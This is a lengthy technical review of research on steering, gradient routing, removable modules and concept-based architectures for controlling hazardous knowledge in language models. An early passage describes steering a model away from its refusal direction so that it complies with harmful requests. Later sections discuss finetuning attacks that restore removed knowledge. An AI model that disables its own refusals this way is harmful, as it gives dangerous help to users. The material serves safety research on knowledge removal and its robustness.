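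The 94.8% is not comparable with the AxBench scores because the test was much more lenient. Davarmanesh and colleagues asked five questions per concept, generated an answer at each of several strengths, and counted a question as a success if any answer expressed the concept. They did not score fluency or relevance separately. If each of ten answers had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. But repeated attempts don't explain the gain from graded labels, because yes-or-no labels did hardly any better when the team tested them over the same range of strengths.

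Davarmanesh and colleagues also used the method to find a direction for refusal and steer a model away from it, which made the model comply with harmful requests. Anyone who can change a model's activations can do the same, and a model that learned the harmful material in pretraining may then give useful answers to such requests.

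## Routing labelled text into removable modules

Steering leaves a model's knowledge in place, while filtering withholds it from every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, was designed to avoid this choice. A core network learns from general text and a small removable module learns from each labelled category, so one trained model can serve users with different permissions.

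### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

The idea comes from gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses a text's label to block the gradient in some parts of the network. In one test, they added extra neurons to a 28-million-parameter model, directed what it learned from stories about forests into those neurons, and deleted them after training. When some forest stories had no label, this removed the subject more effectively than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

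They also routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small part of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting that part at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous-biology text (by 1.69). A short finetuning on web text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two hazardous-biology texts, the loss on that subject was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 on web text.

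*Beyond Data Filtering* improved the method in 2025 with selective gradient masking. This computes every gradient normally, then cancels the updates that a text isn't allowed to make. It disturbs training less, because blocking a gradient partway also changes the updates in earlier layers. It also stops labelled text from changing some shared parameters that the older method had left open. The network has a small removable part, and the label decides how training treats it:

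| Text | Removable part during prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Only the removable part |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |

The team tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Deleting the removable module eliminated slightly more biology knowledge than filtering the training data did. The model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute.

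The method produced a good restricted model, but the complete model was poor at biology even before the deletion. It did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Looser masking reduced this compute shortfall to 30%, though the restricted model then kept slightly more biology knowledge than a model trained on filtered data.

### One training step on each kind of text

GRAM is meant to produce good versions of both. Each layer contains a large core feed-forward network, which processes tokens one at a time, and several much smaller ones, the modules. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever networks are on:

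$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_i$ is module $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The label determines each $m_i$ during training, and the developer sets it afterwards.

The main experiment had four labelled categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for specialised or private code. Each category had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text.

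Suppose the next batch of training text consists of general web pages about volcanoes. The program then

1. switches on the core and, with probability 0.2, one module chosen at random, such as cybersecurity,
2. has the model predict the text and computes the loss, and
3. updates every part that was on.

The random module trains the core to work alongside modules. In tests on children's stories, without this step, the compute ratio on general text was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. Switching on a random module in every general batch made the core depend on the modules, and its ratio with all of them off fell to 0.79.

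If the next batch consists of virology papers instead, the program

1. switches on the core and the virology module, and leaves the other three off,
2. has the model predict the papers from the combined output and computes the loss, and
3. always updates the virology module, but updates the core only with probability 0.5.

The core therefore learns directly from about half of the virology batches. Raising this probability improves the full model but weakens the isolation. In the story tests, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was off.

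### Two permission profiles

A permission profile is a list of the modules that a given user may have. A vaccine laboratory might have only the virology module, while a vetted government research centre might have all four. The table shows the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues measured for these two settings on a model with 800 million parameters. (The users are invented.)

| Text | Vaccine laboratory | Research centre |
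|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Lisp code | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The laboratory's model is nearly as good at virology as an ordinary model and has almost no ability in Lisp. But it predicts cybersecurity papers as well as the ordinary model did about three-quarters of the way through training. Most of that ability seems to come from general text. When the team took a model that had never trained on the labelled categories and added only virology, the ratio for cybersecurity was still 0.72. Filtering out the same papers would therefore also leave much of the model's cybersecurity ability in place.

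The research centre's setting has more than one module on at once, which never happened in training, so it wasn't obvious that it would work. It worked fairly well, with a small loss on general text. If every combination works, one training run with four modules gives 16 possible profiles, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

A developer can also give a user part of a capability. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Performance on the module's subject rose steadily with that number, while performance on general text stayed the same.

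### GRAM and separately filtered models

The team first compared GRAM with filtering on stories labelled by topic, using a 26-million-parameter model. Given a prompt in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model wrote about a small alien with its "Alien Encounters" module on and about tiny robots with it off. The compute ratio on alien stories was 0.99 with the module and 0.69 without it, almost the same as for models trained with and without those stories, respectively. "Bygone Eras" was much harder to remove. Even a model that had never trained on that topic had a ratio of about 0.90, presumably because it could learn most of the same content from other stories.

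In a separate test, the number of labelled topics rose from 4 to 20. Performance stayed about the same on general stories and on topics whose module was on, but topics whose module was off became slightly harder to suppress.

The next table gives results for the 800-million-parameter models. Each compute ratio averages five profiles, one with no specialised subjects and four with one subject each. The last column shows the ratio for switched-off or removed subjects after finetuning on about half a million tokens from each.

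| Method | Models needed | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering, then LoRA | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 5 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. It appeared to remove the most before the finetuning attack, but the attack restored nearly everything. GRAM resisted the attack far better, though not quite as well as filtering.

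GRAM scored higher than filtering on the subjects that were kept, but this is weak evidence that routing teaches a subject better. GRAM's training used the labelled text three or four times as often as normal, to compensate for a flaw in how the program combined updates from different batches. Roland and colleagues also suggest that training on all four subjects may have helped with each of them.

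The more important comparison is with LoRA, where the developer trains a filtered model, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added parameters for each subject. This also gives a single model with capabilities that can be switched on and off, and it did slightly better than GRAM at removal and at resisting finetuning. But when all the additions were on at once, its compute ratio on general text fell from 0.95 to 0.76, while GRAM's fell only from 0.96 to 0.90. Based on these results, a developer who has reliable labels and never needs to combine subjects would have little reason to prefer GRAM.

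GRAM's training was slightly shorter to make up for the modules, so it used the same compute as training one ordinary model. Training five filtered models took five times as much. The four modules had about 49 million parameters each and together made the stored model about a quarter larger. A user with one module runs only that module and the core.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team repeated the experiment at seven model sizes and increased the training text in proportion. The table shows the average compute ratios for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp in models that kept only virology.

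| Parameters | Removed, GRAM | Removed, filtering | After finetuning, GRAM | After finetuning, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 400 million | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every model size, and removal became more effective as the models grew. This trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one training run each. The ratios compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to lack knowledge of.

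Part of the improvement after finetuning comes from how the test was set up. The attacker had about half a million tokens per subject for every model size. That was over a fifth of the smallest model's pretraining data on each subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's compute ratio on virology rose to 1.51, compared with 1.01 for filtering. For that run, the team had fixed the flaw in combining updates but still trained on extra virology text meant to compensate for the flaw. They regard the score as an anomaly rather than a benefit of scale.

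### How modules absorb unlabelled text

Absorption is a network's tendency to use an already specialised module for related unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this happens because labelled examples first give the module features useful for the subject. Those features then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less about that subject.

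In an invented example, an unlabelled virology paper contains the word "capsid", which means the protein shell of a virus. The core alone would give the word a probability of 0.05. With the standard training loss, the pressure to raise the correct token's score is one minus its probability, or 0.95. If the virology module is also on and has already learned the word from labelled papers, the two together might give it a probability of 0.60. That would reduce the pressure to 0.40, and part of the resulting update would go to the module.

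This explanation requires the module to be on when the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested an alternative design called DEMix, which gives each category its own feed-forward network and uses only one at a time. Its general network learned about forests from the unlabelled stories, and deleting the forest network removed this knowledge only if every forest story had a label.

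*Beyond Data Filtering* measured how much unwanted knowledge ends up outside the removable module. The team trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the module was deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have leaked with filtering. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

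The team also measured which parameters unlabelled text would change if nothing were masked. Spanish changed the removable part much more than English did, as expected under the absorption account. But the two languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts, which is harder to reconcile with such low leakage. The team suggests that the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size.

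When the labels also marked some English text as Spanish, routing still removed more Spanish than filtering did, unless the labels identified every Spanish story. The routed model's English was usually worse than the filtered model's, and the gap was largest when the labels were most accurate. A developer who has nearly perfect labels and needs only one restricted model should therefore probably filter.

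The Wikipedia experiment is a more realistic test because its labelling errors came from a real classifier, which gave each article a single subject. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment contain some biology, but filtering them out along with the biology articles badly damaged the model's knowledge of those subjects. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than this strict filter and did less damage to the related subjects, though more damage than a filter that removed only the biology articles.

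Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with half of all labels missing, on models with 400 million parameters. When a batch had no label, they switched on and updated the core and every module. They had to make the modules much smaller to get good results. GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Finetuning on a small amount of text raised GRAM's ratio to 0.76 and left filtering's at 0.85, so an attacker could undo over half of GRAM's advantage over filtering.

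In both the Spanish test and this one, labels were missing at random. A classifier that misses nearly every paper on one rare technique is a harder case, because the module might have few related examples to learn from. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future work. They also have not confirmed that GRAM's advantage comes from absorption.

### The full model still holds the knowledge

With GRAM, a developer can change each user's permissions after training, for example by adding a module when someone passes a security check or withdrawing one after misuse. Users can't restore a withdrawn module by prompting the model.

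However, the developer has to protect the full model, which contains every module. Someone who steals it gets the virology module along with the core, and an employee or a software error could switch that module on for the wrong user. A filtered model has no such module. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can delete the modules first, which protects almost as well as filtering, but the published version then lacks those capabilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* also predicts that removal by routing, like filtering, will protect less well when a user puts the missing information in the prompt.

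Like token filtering, GRAM has difficulty separating dangerous subjects from harmless ones that depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues raise this problem, and the high cybersecurity score in the vaccine laboratory's profile may be an example of it. They measured only how well models predict text, so the modules' effect on practical tasks is uncertain. They also warn that GRAM would make a large company's training much more complex. Researchers at Anthropic took part in the work, but according to the project's web page, it is preliminary and the company has not applied it to its production models.

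Nor do Roland and colleagues know whether the separation would survive post-training. Later work offers some evidence on this, using a different method. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, moved hazardous knowledge into removable parts of models that had already finished pretraining. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has four main steps:

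1. It finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, copies them, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, while teaching the router to send each kind of text to the right group.
3. It deletes the copies and applies a light round of the unlearning method RMU, because some hazardous knowledge remains elsewhere.
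4. It puts the copies back for post-training, then deletes them again before public release.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. The public version's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% over 250 million tokens of ordinary finetuning. The score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

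This suggests that a removable part can keep serving its purpose through post-training. But the copies were in place during that finetuning and could absorb hazardous knowledge as it returned. Someone who downloads and finetunes the public version doesn't have the copies, so the result is better evidence about a developer's own post-training than about an attack.

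## Steerling-8B, a model that predicts text through labelled concepts

Roland and colleagues tested removable modules with at most 20 labelled topics. Guide Labs wanted controls for all 33,732 labels in Atlas, far too many to give each its own module, so it built the labels into how its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, chooses words. Before every prediction, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum of concepts that a user can turn up or down. All the Steerling-8B results below come from Guide Labs itself.

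### The hidden state as a sum of concepts

At each position, the last layer of a language model produces a hidden state $h$, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 activations. An ordinary model multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, which gives the token's score. Steerling-8B has a concept module between these two steps. The module rebuilds the hidden state as

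$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers the known concepts, which are the Atlas labels. A small network computes an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each known concept from $h$. $K_i$ is the concept's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns in training. The second sum covers 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of $h$ after subtracting both sums.

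Because a token's score is just $\bar h$ multiplied by $W_y$, it splits into the same parts:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i^\top W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j^\top W_y) + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

After training, $K_i^\top W_y$ is a fixed number that measures how strongly concept $i$ favours token $y$. Multiplying it by the concept's activation gives the concept's exact contribution to that token's score.

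In an invented example, the text so far is "The goalkeeper's lawyer waited for the", and the only candidates for the next word are "verdict" and "whistle". Two known concepts and one unknown concept are active.

| Part | Activation | Contribution to "verdict" | Contribution to "whistle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (known) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Court cases (known) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
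| Unknown concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Residual | | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score | | 4.8 | 2.6 |

The difference of 2.2 gives "verdict" a probability of 90%. Setting "Court cases" to zero changes the scores to 1.2 and 3.5, and the probability of "verdict" falls to 9%. A reader can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

The exact arithmetic covers only this last step, not how the earlier layers produced the activation of 0.9 for "Court cases". Only training can make the model rely on its named concepts, because the equation holds whether or not it uses them. The residual makes up any difference, so $\bar h$ always equals $h$ when the residual is complete. If every activation were zero, the residual would contain the whole hidden state and the decomposition would still be exact. A program that turns a concept down therefore has to keep the residual fixed,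 because recalculating it would put back whatever the edit removed.

### Training on hidden tokens

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. During training, a random share of the tokens in a text is hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, which all start hidden, and at each step it fills in the one it is most confident about. It can use all the earlier blocks when it fills in a new one. The concept module doesn't depend on this design, and Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller next-token models with the module.

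### The four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, which have equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}.$$

The first is the usual loss on the hidden tokens, calculated from the rebuilt state $\bar h$. Training also drops part of the residual at random, so the model can't rely on it too heavily.

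The second loss trains the known concepts. Atlas labels apply to whole chunks, so the model only needs to find a labelled concept in at least one of the chunk's hidden tokens. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$, the probability for the chunk is

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

Suppose a chunk has three hidden tokens, and the activations for "vaccines" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. If the chunk has the label, the loss for this concept is −log 0.784 = 0.24. If it doesn't, the loss is −log 0.216 = 1.53.

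The formula can give a high probability when one token activates strongly or when many activate weakly. For example, a hundred hidden tokens with activations of 0.015 each give a probability of about 0.78. The loss therefore gives little guidance about where in the chunk the concept is. It also treats a missing label as a "no", which Guide Labs had avoided when it trained the Atlas annotator.

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 on held-out text is weak evidence that it detects concepts well. The loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of them absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten labels, a model that gave every concept the same small probability without reading the text would have a loss of about 0.0027.

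The third loss, reconstruction, trains the unknown concepts to represent what the labels leave out. The program subtracts the embeddings of the chunk's labelled concepts from $h$, and the unknown concepts have to match the remainder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \big\|\hat u - (h - \hat k^{\text{true}})\big\|^2,$$

averaged over the hidden tokens. Here $\hat u$ is the sum over unknown concepts and $\hat k^{\text{true}}$ is the sum over known concepts with the true labels in place of the model's estimates. The better the match, the less the residual has to carry.

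Reconstruction alone would allow the unknown concepts to duplicate the known ones. The fourth loss, independence, discourages this by measuring how closely the two sums vary together from token to token. If the unknown sum always moves in a certain direction when "Football" becomes active, the loss rises. This loss detects only linear relationships, so the two sums can still share information in nonlinear ways.

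### Concept leakage

An activation is supposed to record how strongly its concept is present, but the text loss rewards any information that helps to predict words, so the activation can come to carry other information too, which is called concept leakage. For example, the model might give "sports" an activation of 0.90 in articles about men and 0.95 in articles about women. Both values satisfy the label, and the difference can help the model choose between "his" and "her". The arithmetic of the scores remains exact, but the name "sports" no longer describes everything the activation does, so turning it down could also change the pronouns.

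Madsen and colleagues counter leakage with teacher forcing, which sometimes replaces the model's estimates of the known concepts with the true labels before the model predicts the text. A label records only whether the concept is present, so it can't carry hidden information. Teacher forcing also helps early in training, when the model's estimates are unreliable. Training always uses the true labels at first, then reduces their use to half of the time by the middle of pretraining. A later stage reduces it to zero, because the finished model has to work without supplied labels.

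They tested the schedule on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. To check what each concept had come to mean, they listed the tokens that its embedding favoured most, and a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was about 3.7 when training kept using true labels half the time and 2.6 when it phased them out completely during pretraining. General ability was the same in both cases. Teacher forcing therefore seems to keep concepts close to their names.

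The rating doesn't measure leakage directly, though. The tokens that "sports" makes more likely could all be about sport even if small changes in its activation carry information about gender. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict gender from the "sports" activation alone.

### Adding and suppressing concepts

To steer towards a concept, the program scales its embedding to length 1, giving a direction $e_c$, and adds it to the activations at every hidden token:

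$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, e_c.$$

It repeats this at a chosen layer and every layer after it. The program sets the strength $\gamma$ separately for each concept, so that the largest possible effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

This is activation steering, except that nobody has to estimate the direction afterwards, because Steerling-8B learned $K_c$ as a parameter and uses it in its predictions. But the vector is added before the concept module and passes through several more layers, so simple arithmetic no longer gives its effect on the scores.

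To suppress a concept, the program uses a negative $\gamma$ and also lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept favours:

$$\ell_y \leftarrow \ell_y - s\,\max(0,\ e_c^\top W_y),$$

where $s$ sets the strength. The maximum prevents a side effect visible in the goalkeeper example, where removing "Court cases" raised the score of "whistle" by 0.9. In one of Madsen and colleagues' examples, plain subtraction of a publishing concept promoted unrelated tokens such as "breakpoints". With the maximum in place, the score of "whistle" would stay at 2.6.

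The penalty is the same wherever the token appears, because the formula doesn't include the concept's activation. Suppressing "Court cases" would therefore also make the word "court" less likely in an article about tennis.

### Steering tests

Guide Labs published its first measurements in February 2026. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) added each of 100 concepts to 20 prompts. A language model then scored every continuation from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and, separately, on how well it was written. The test had no comparison with prompting.

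Madsen and colleagues later tested 72 randomly chosen concepts in a similar way and also tested prompting, which puts the concept's name and description before the text. They tested the model after its main pretraining run and again after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test, no steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
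| February test, steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Nguyen concludes from the February test that both expression and quality stayed high under steering. That is generous for expression, since the February average was below 1, the score the judge in the later tests was told to give when a concept was only weakly present.

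In the later test, steering expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, but prompting scored higher overall. Much of its advantage came from better writing. Compared with no steering, prompting raised quality by 0.48, probably because the description gave the model something to write about, while steering lowered it by 0.14. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength.

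Madsen and colleagues attribute these problems to the fact that the model had never met an added embedding during training. They therefore interrupted mid-training with four short phases of steering practice, using about 400 million tokens with labels on individual tokens. In these phases, the program added a concept's embedding and trained the model on two further losses:

- One rewarded a high activation of the added concept.
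- The other rewarded putting probability on words that are unusually common in text about the concept.

The second loss could inflate the results somewhat if the judge gives credit for characteristic words in writing that has little to do with the concept.

In a separate experiment, ordinary mid-training on a mix rich in mathematics, with no steering practice, produced most of the improvement in how strongly the model expressed concepts, raising the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208. Adding the practice raised that score only to 1.244, but improved the quality of the model's steered writing from 0.989 to 1.139. General ability barely changed.

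After the full mid-training run, steering scored 1.148, almost the same as prompting before mid-training (1.156). Mid-training may also have improved the model's response to prompts, and the comparison includes no prompting score from after mid-training, so it doesn't show whether steering caught up.

The harmonic means also make typical individual answers look better than they are, because they are calculated from average scores. If one continuation scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scored 0 and 2, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, although neither text would be useful. When Madsen and colleagues instead calculated the harmonic mean for each continuation and averaged the results, the mid-trained model scored 0.963.

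The results would be more informative with a comparison to a vector estimated from an ordinary model of the same size. The main argument for learning directions in pretraining is that they should work better than estimated ones, but the tests don't check this. A comparison with a different judge would also help, because Mistral-Small-3.1 wrote the tags behind Atlas, named the concepts and judged the later steering tests. If it applies a concept wrongly, it could give high scores to text that repeats the error.

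All these scores are for adding concepts. Nguyen illustrates suppression with a text about a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit, which the model is meant to continue without discussing tenancy law. A developer who wants to prevent harmful output would need success rates over many such cases.

### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues trained small next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, to measure the module's effect on loss. For each type, they compared several model sizes at each of four compute budgets and recorded the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law in which the loss is proportional to $C^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute. A more negative $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

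| Type of model | $\alpha$ without concepts | $\alpha$ with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. Their results support the claim that the amount is fixed better than the claim that it is small. The exponents show how fast the losses fall, but not how far apart they are at a given budget, which a developer also needs to know.

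The steeper slopes are also partly due to the module's fixed size. The module accounts for about 89% of all parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter core, which puts the smallest models at a severe disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The slopes may no longer be steeper once that disadvantage is gone.

The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's 8 billion parameters. Most of these are in two tables for the known concepts, one for estimating the activations and one for the embeddings, which together hold 2 × 4,096 × 33,732 numbers, or about 276 million. The share would fall below 1% in the largest current models, but only if the list of concepts stayed the same. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. With this design and model width, a million known concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as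 Steerling-8B has in total. The company already compresses the embeddings of the unknown concepts about fifteenfold, and would presumably have to do the same for the known ones.

Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens in the main run and 150 billion in mid-training. Its loss was 2.72, worse than the 2.61 that Madsen and colleagues predicted from the small models. The next table gives the average scores of Steerling-8B and other open models on seven benchmarks. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

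| Model before post-training | Average |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 percentage points below the other six models' average of 57.8%, a relative gap of roughly 10%. Compared with individual models, it ranges from slightly ahead of LLaMA 2 to almost 16 points behind OLMo 2.

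The gap was larger after post-training. On a different set of six benchmarks, the version of Steerling-8B finetuned to follow instructions averaged 33.6%, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five comparable models. Differences in post-training could explain part of this, but the 10% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to the assistant people would use.

Neither comparison isolates how much the concepts hurt performance, because the models also differ in their data, compute and basic design. Steerling-8B's MMLU score also fell for a reason unrelated to the concepts. In the second half of pretraining, the training program hid so many tokens that the model had little context left, and the score dropped by about a quarter from its peak. A gentler schedule in mid-training more than reversed the drop. The cleanest test would compare Steerling-8B with a second 8-billion-parameter model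 trained the same way but without the concept module.

### What the named concepts leave out

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts by adding the sizes of the known and unknown concepts' contributions to a token's score, then dividing by that sum plus the size of the residual. For "verdict" in the goalkeeper example, the known concepts contribute 4.0, the unknown concept 0.5 and the residual 0.3, so the share is 4.5 / 4.8, or 94%. Steerling-8B averaged 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after post-training.

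These figures overstate how much a user can control by name, because they include the unknown concepts. There are three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, and after mid-training up to 128 unknown concepts can be active at once, compared with 32 known ones. Much of a high percentage could therefore come from concepts without names. A concept's contribution can also count towards the percentage without affecting which word the model chooses, as in the example, where the unknown concept adds 0.5 to both words.

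The residual may matter more than its share of 10% to 12% suggests. Madsen and colleagues decided to keep it after testing its removal in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing it raised the concepts' share to 100% by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from about 36% to 31%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

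The unknown concepts make it harder for a developer to suppress a subject. If Atlas fails to label a passage about viruses, the reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the labels didn't cover, including the virology. Turning off every known concept related to virology would not affect what the unknown concepts had learned.

The independence loss, which is meant to keep the two groups separate, rose from 1.55 after mid-training to 2.86 after post-training, meaning the groups overlapped more. Madsen and colleagues suggest that conversations may make concepts harder to predict, because a question and its answer often express different ones.

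A useful test of control, modelled on the one for removable modules, would be to suppress all the concepts related to virology and then measure how well the model still predicts virology papers. Even if the suppression worked well, it would, like other kinds of steering, protect a model only while its developer controls how it runs.

### CoCoMix and concepts from another model

A model can also learn to predict concepts that no one has labelled in the text. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, took theirs from the activations of GPT-2. Their method, CoCoMix, was designed mainly to make pretraining more efficient, and works as follows:

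1. A small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reads the training text, and a sparse autoencoder turns its activations into features.
2. The program estimates how much each feature affects GPT-2's prediction of the next token and selects the most influential ones. A feature can be active without being of any use for the next word, so activity alone isn't enough.
3. The new model learns to predict the selected features from its own hidden state.
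4. It compresses its predictions into one vector and inserts that vector after the token's hidden state, so that the remaining layers process both.

If $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and $\hat c_t$ is the concept vector, the later layers receive

$$h_1, \hat c_1, h_2, \hat c_2, \dots, h_t, \hat c_t.$$

In a run with 1.38 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, CoCoMix matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. In shorter runs on 20 billion tokens, it raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 48.7% to 49.7%. Training the model to imitate GPT-2's predictions gave 49.1%, so the features were somewhat more useful than those predictions.

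The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in tokens, because the inserted vectors make the later layers process twice as many positions. If this raised the compute per token by more than about 27%, the saving would disappear. Tack and colleagues confirm that CoCoMix uses more compute per token than ordinary training, but less than another method that inserts pause tokens.

CoCoMix needs no labelled corpus, and its targets apply to individual tokens instead of whole chunks. But the developer doesn't choose the concepts. They are whatever features the autoencoder found in GPT-2, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. Atlas concepts have names before training begins, so a developer can more easily find the one they want to control.

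Tack and colleagues present the predicted concepts as a way to inspect and steer the model, and a user can change them during generation. But the ordinary hidden states still pass through the later layers alongside the concept vectors, so removing a concept from $\hat c_t$ leaves any information about it in $h_t$. Similarly, editing a named concept in Steerling-8B leaves the unknown concepts and the residual in place. CoCoMix also doesn't split a word's score into separate contributions, because the concept vectors pass through several layers before the model chooses a word.

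## MANCELLE, a model with a separate input for concept labels

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains that every prediction in Steerling-8B passes through concepts. The model computes those concepts from the text it is reading, so whoever writes the text can influence them. Castillo and colleagues tried to prevent this with MANCELLE, a model that receives concept labels through a separate input that a prompt can't rewrite. They trained versions with 3 billion and 400 million parameters, then tested whether the labels still worked when a prompt conflicted with them.

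### From 65,536 features to 844 labels

The method extends conditional training from two tags, good and bad, to hundreds of labels. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, which reads the activations of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. A program cuts each document into passages of 128 tokens and runs each passage through Gemma separately, so the features reflect only that passage. A feature counts as active on a passage if it is active on at least one token.

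By this measure, an average passage has more than 1,000 active features, and many of them are redundant or hard to interpret. Castillo and colleagues reduced the list in four steps:

1. They dropped features that were extremely rare or active on more than half of passages. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then read the descriptions and examples of the rest and rejected those that looked inconsistent. This left 16,261 features.
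2. They merged features with nearly synonymous descriptions, which gave 4,304 groups.
3. They combined related groups, which gave 1,714.
4. They chose the 844 groups that together covered the corpus best while keeping the number active on a passage to about 100.

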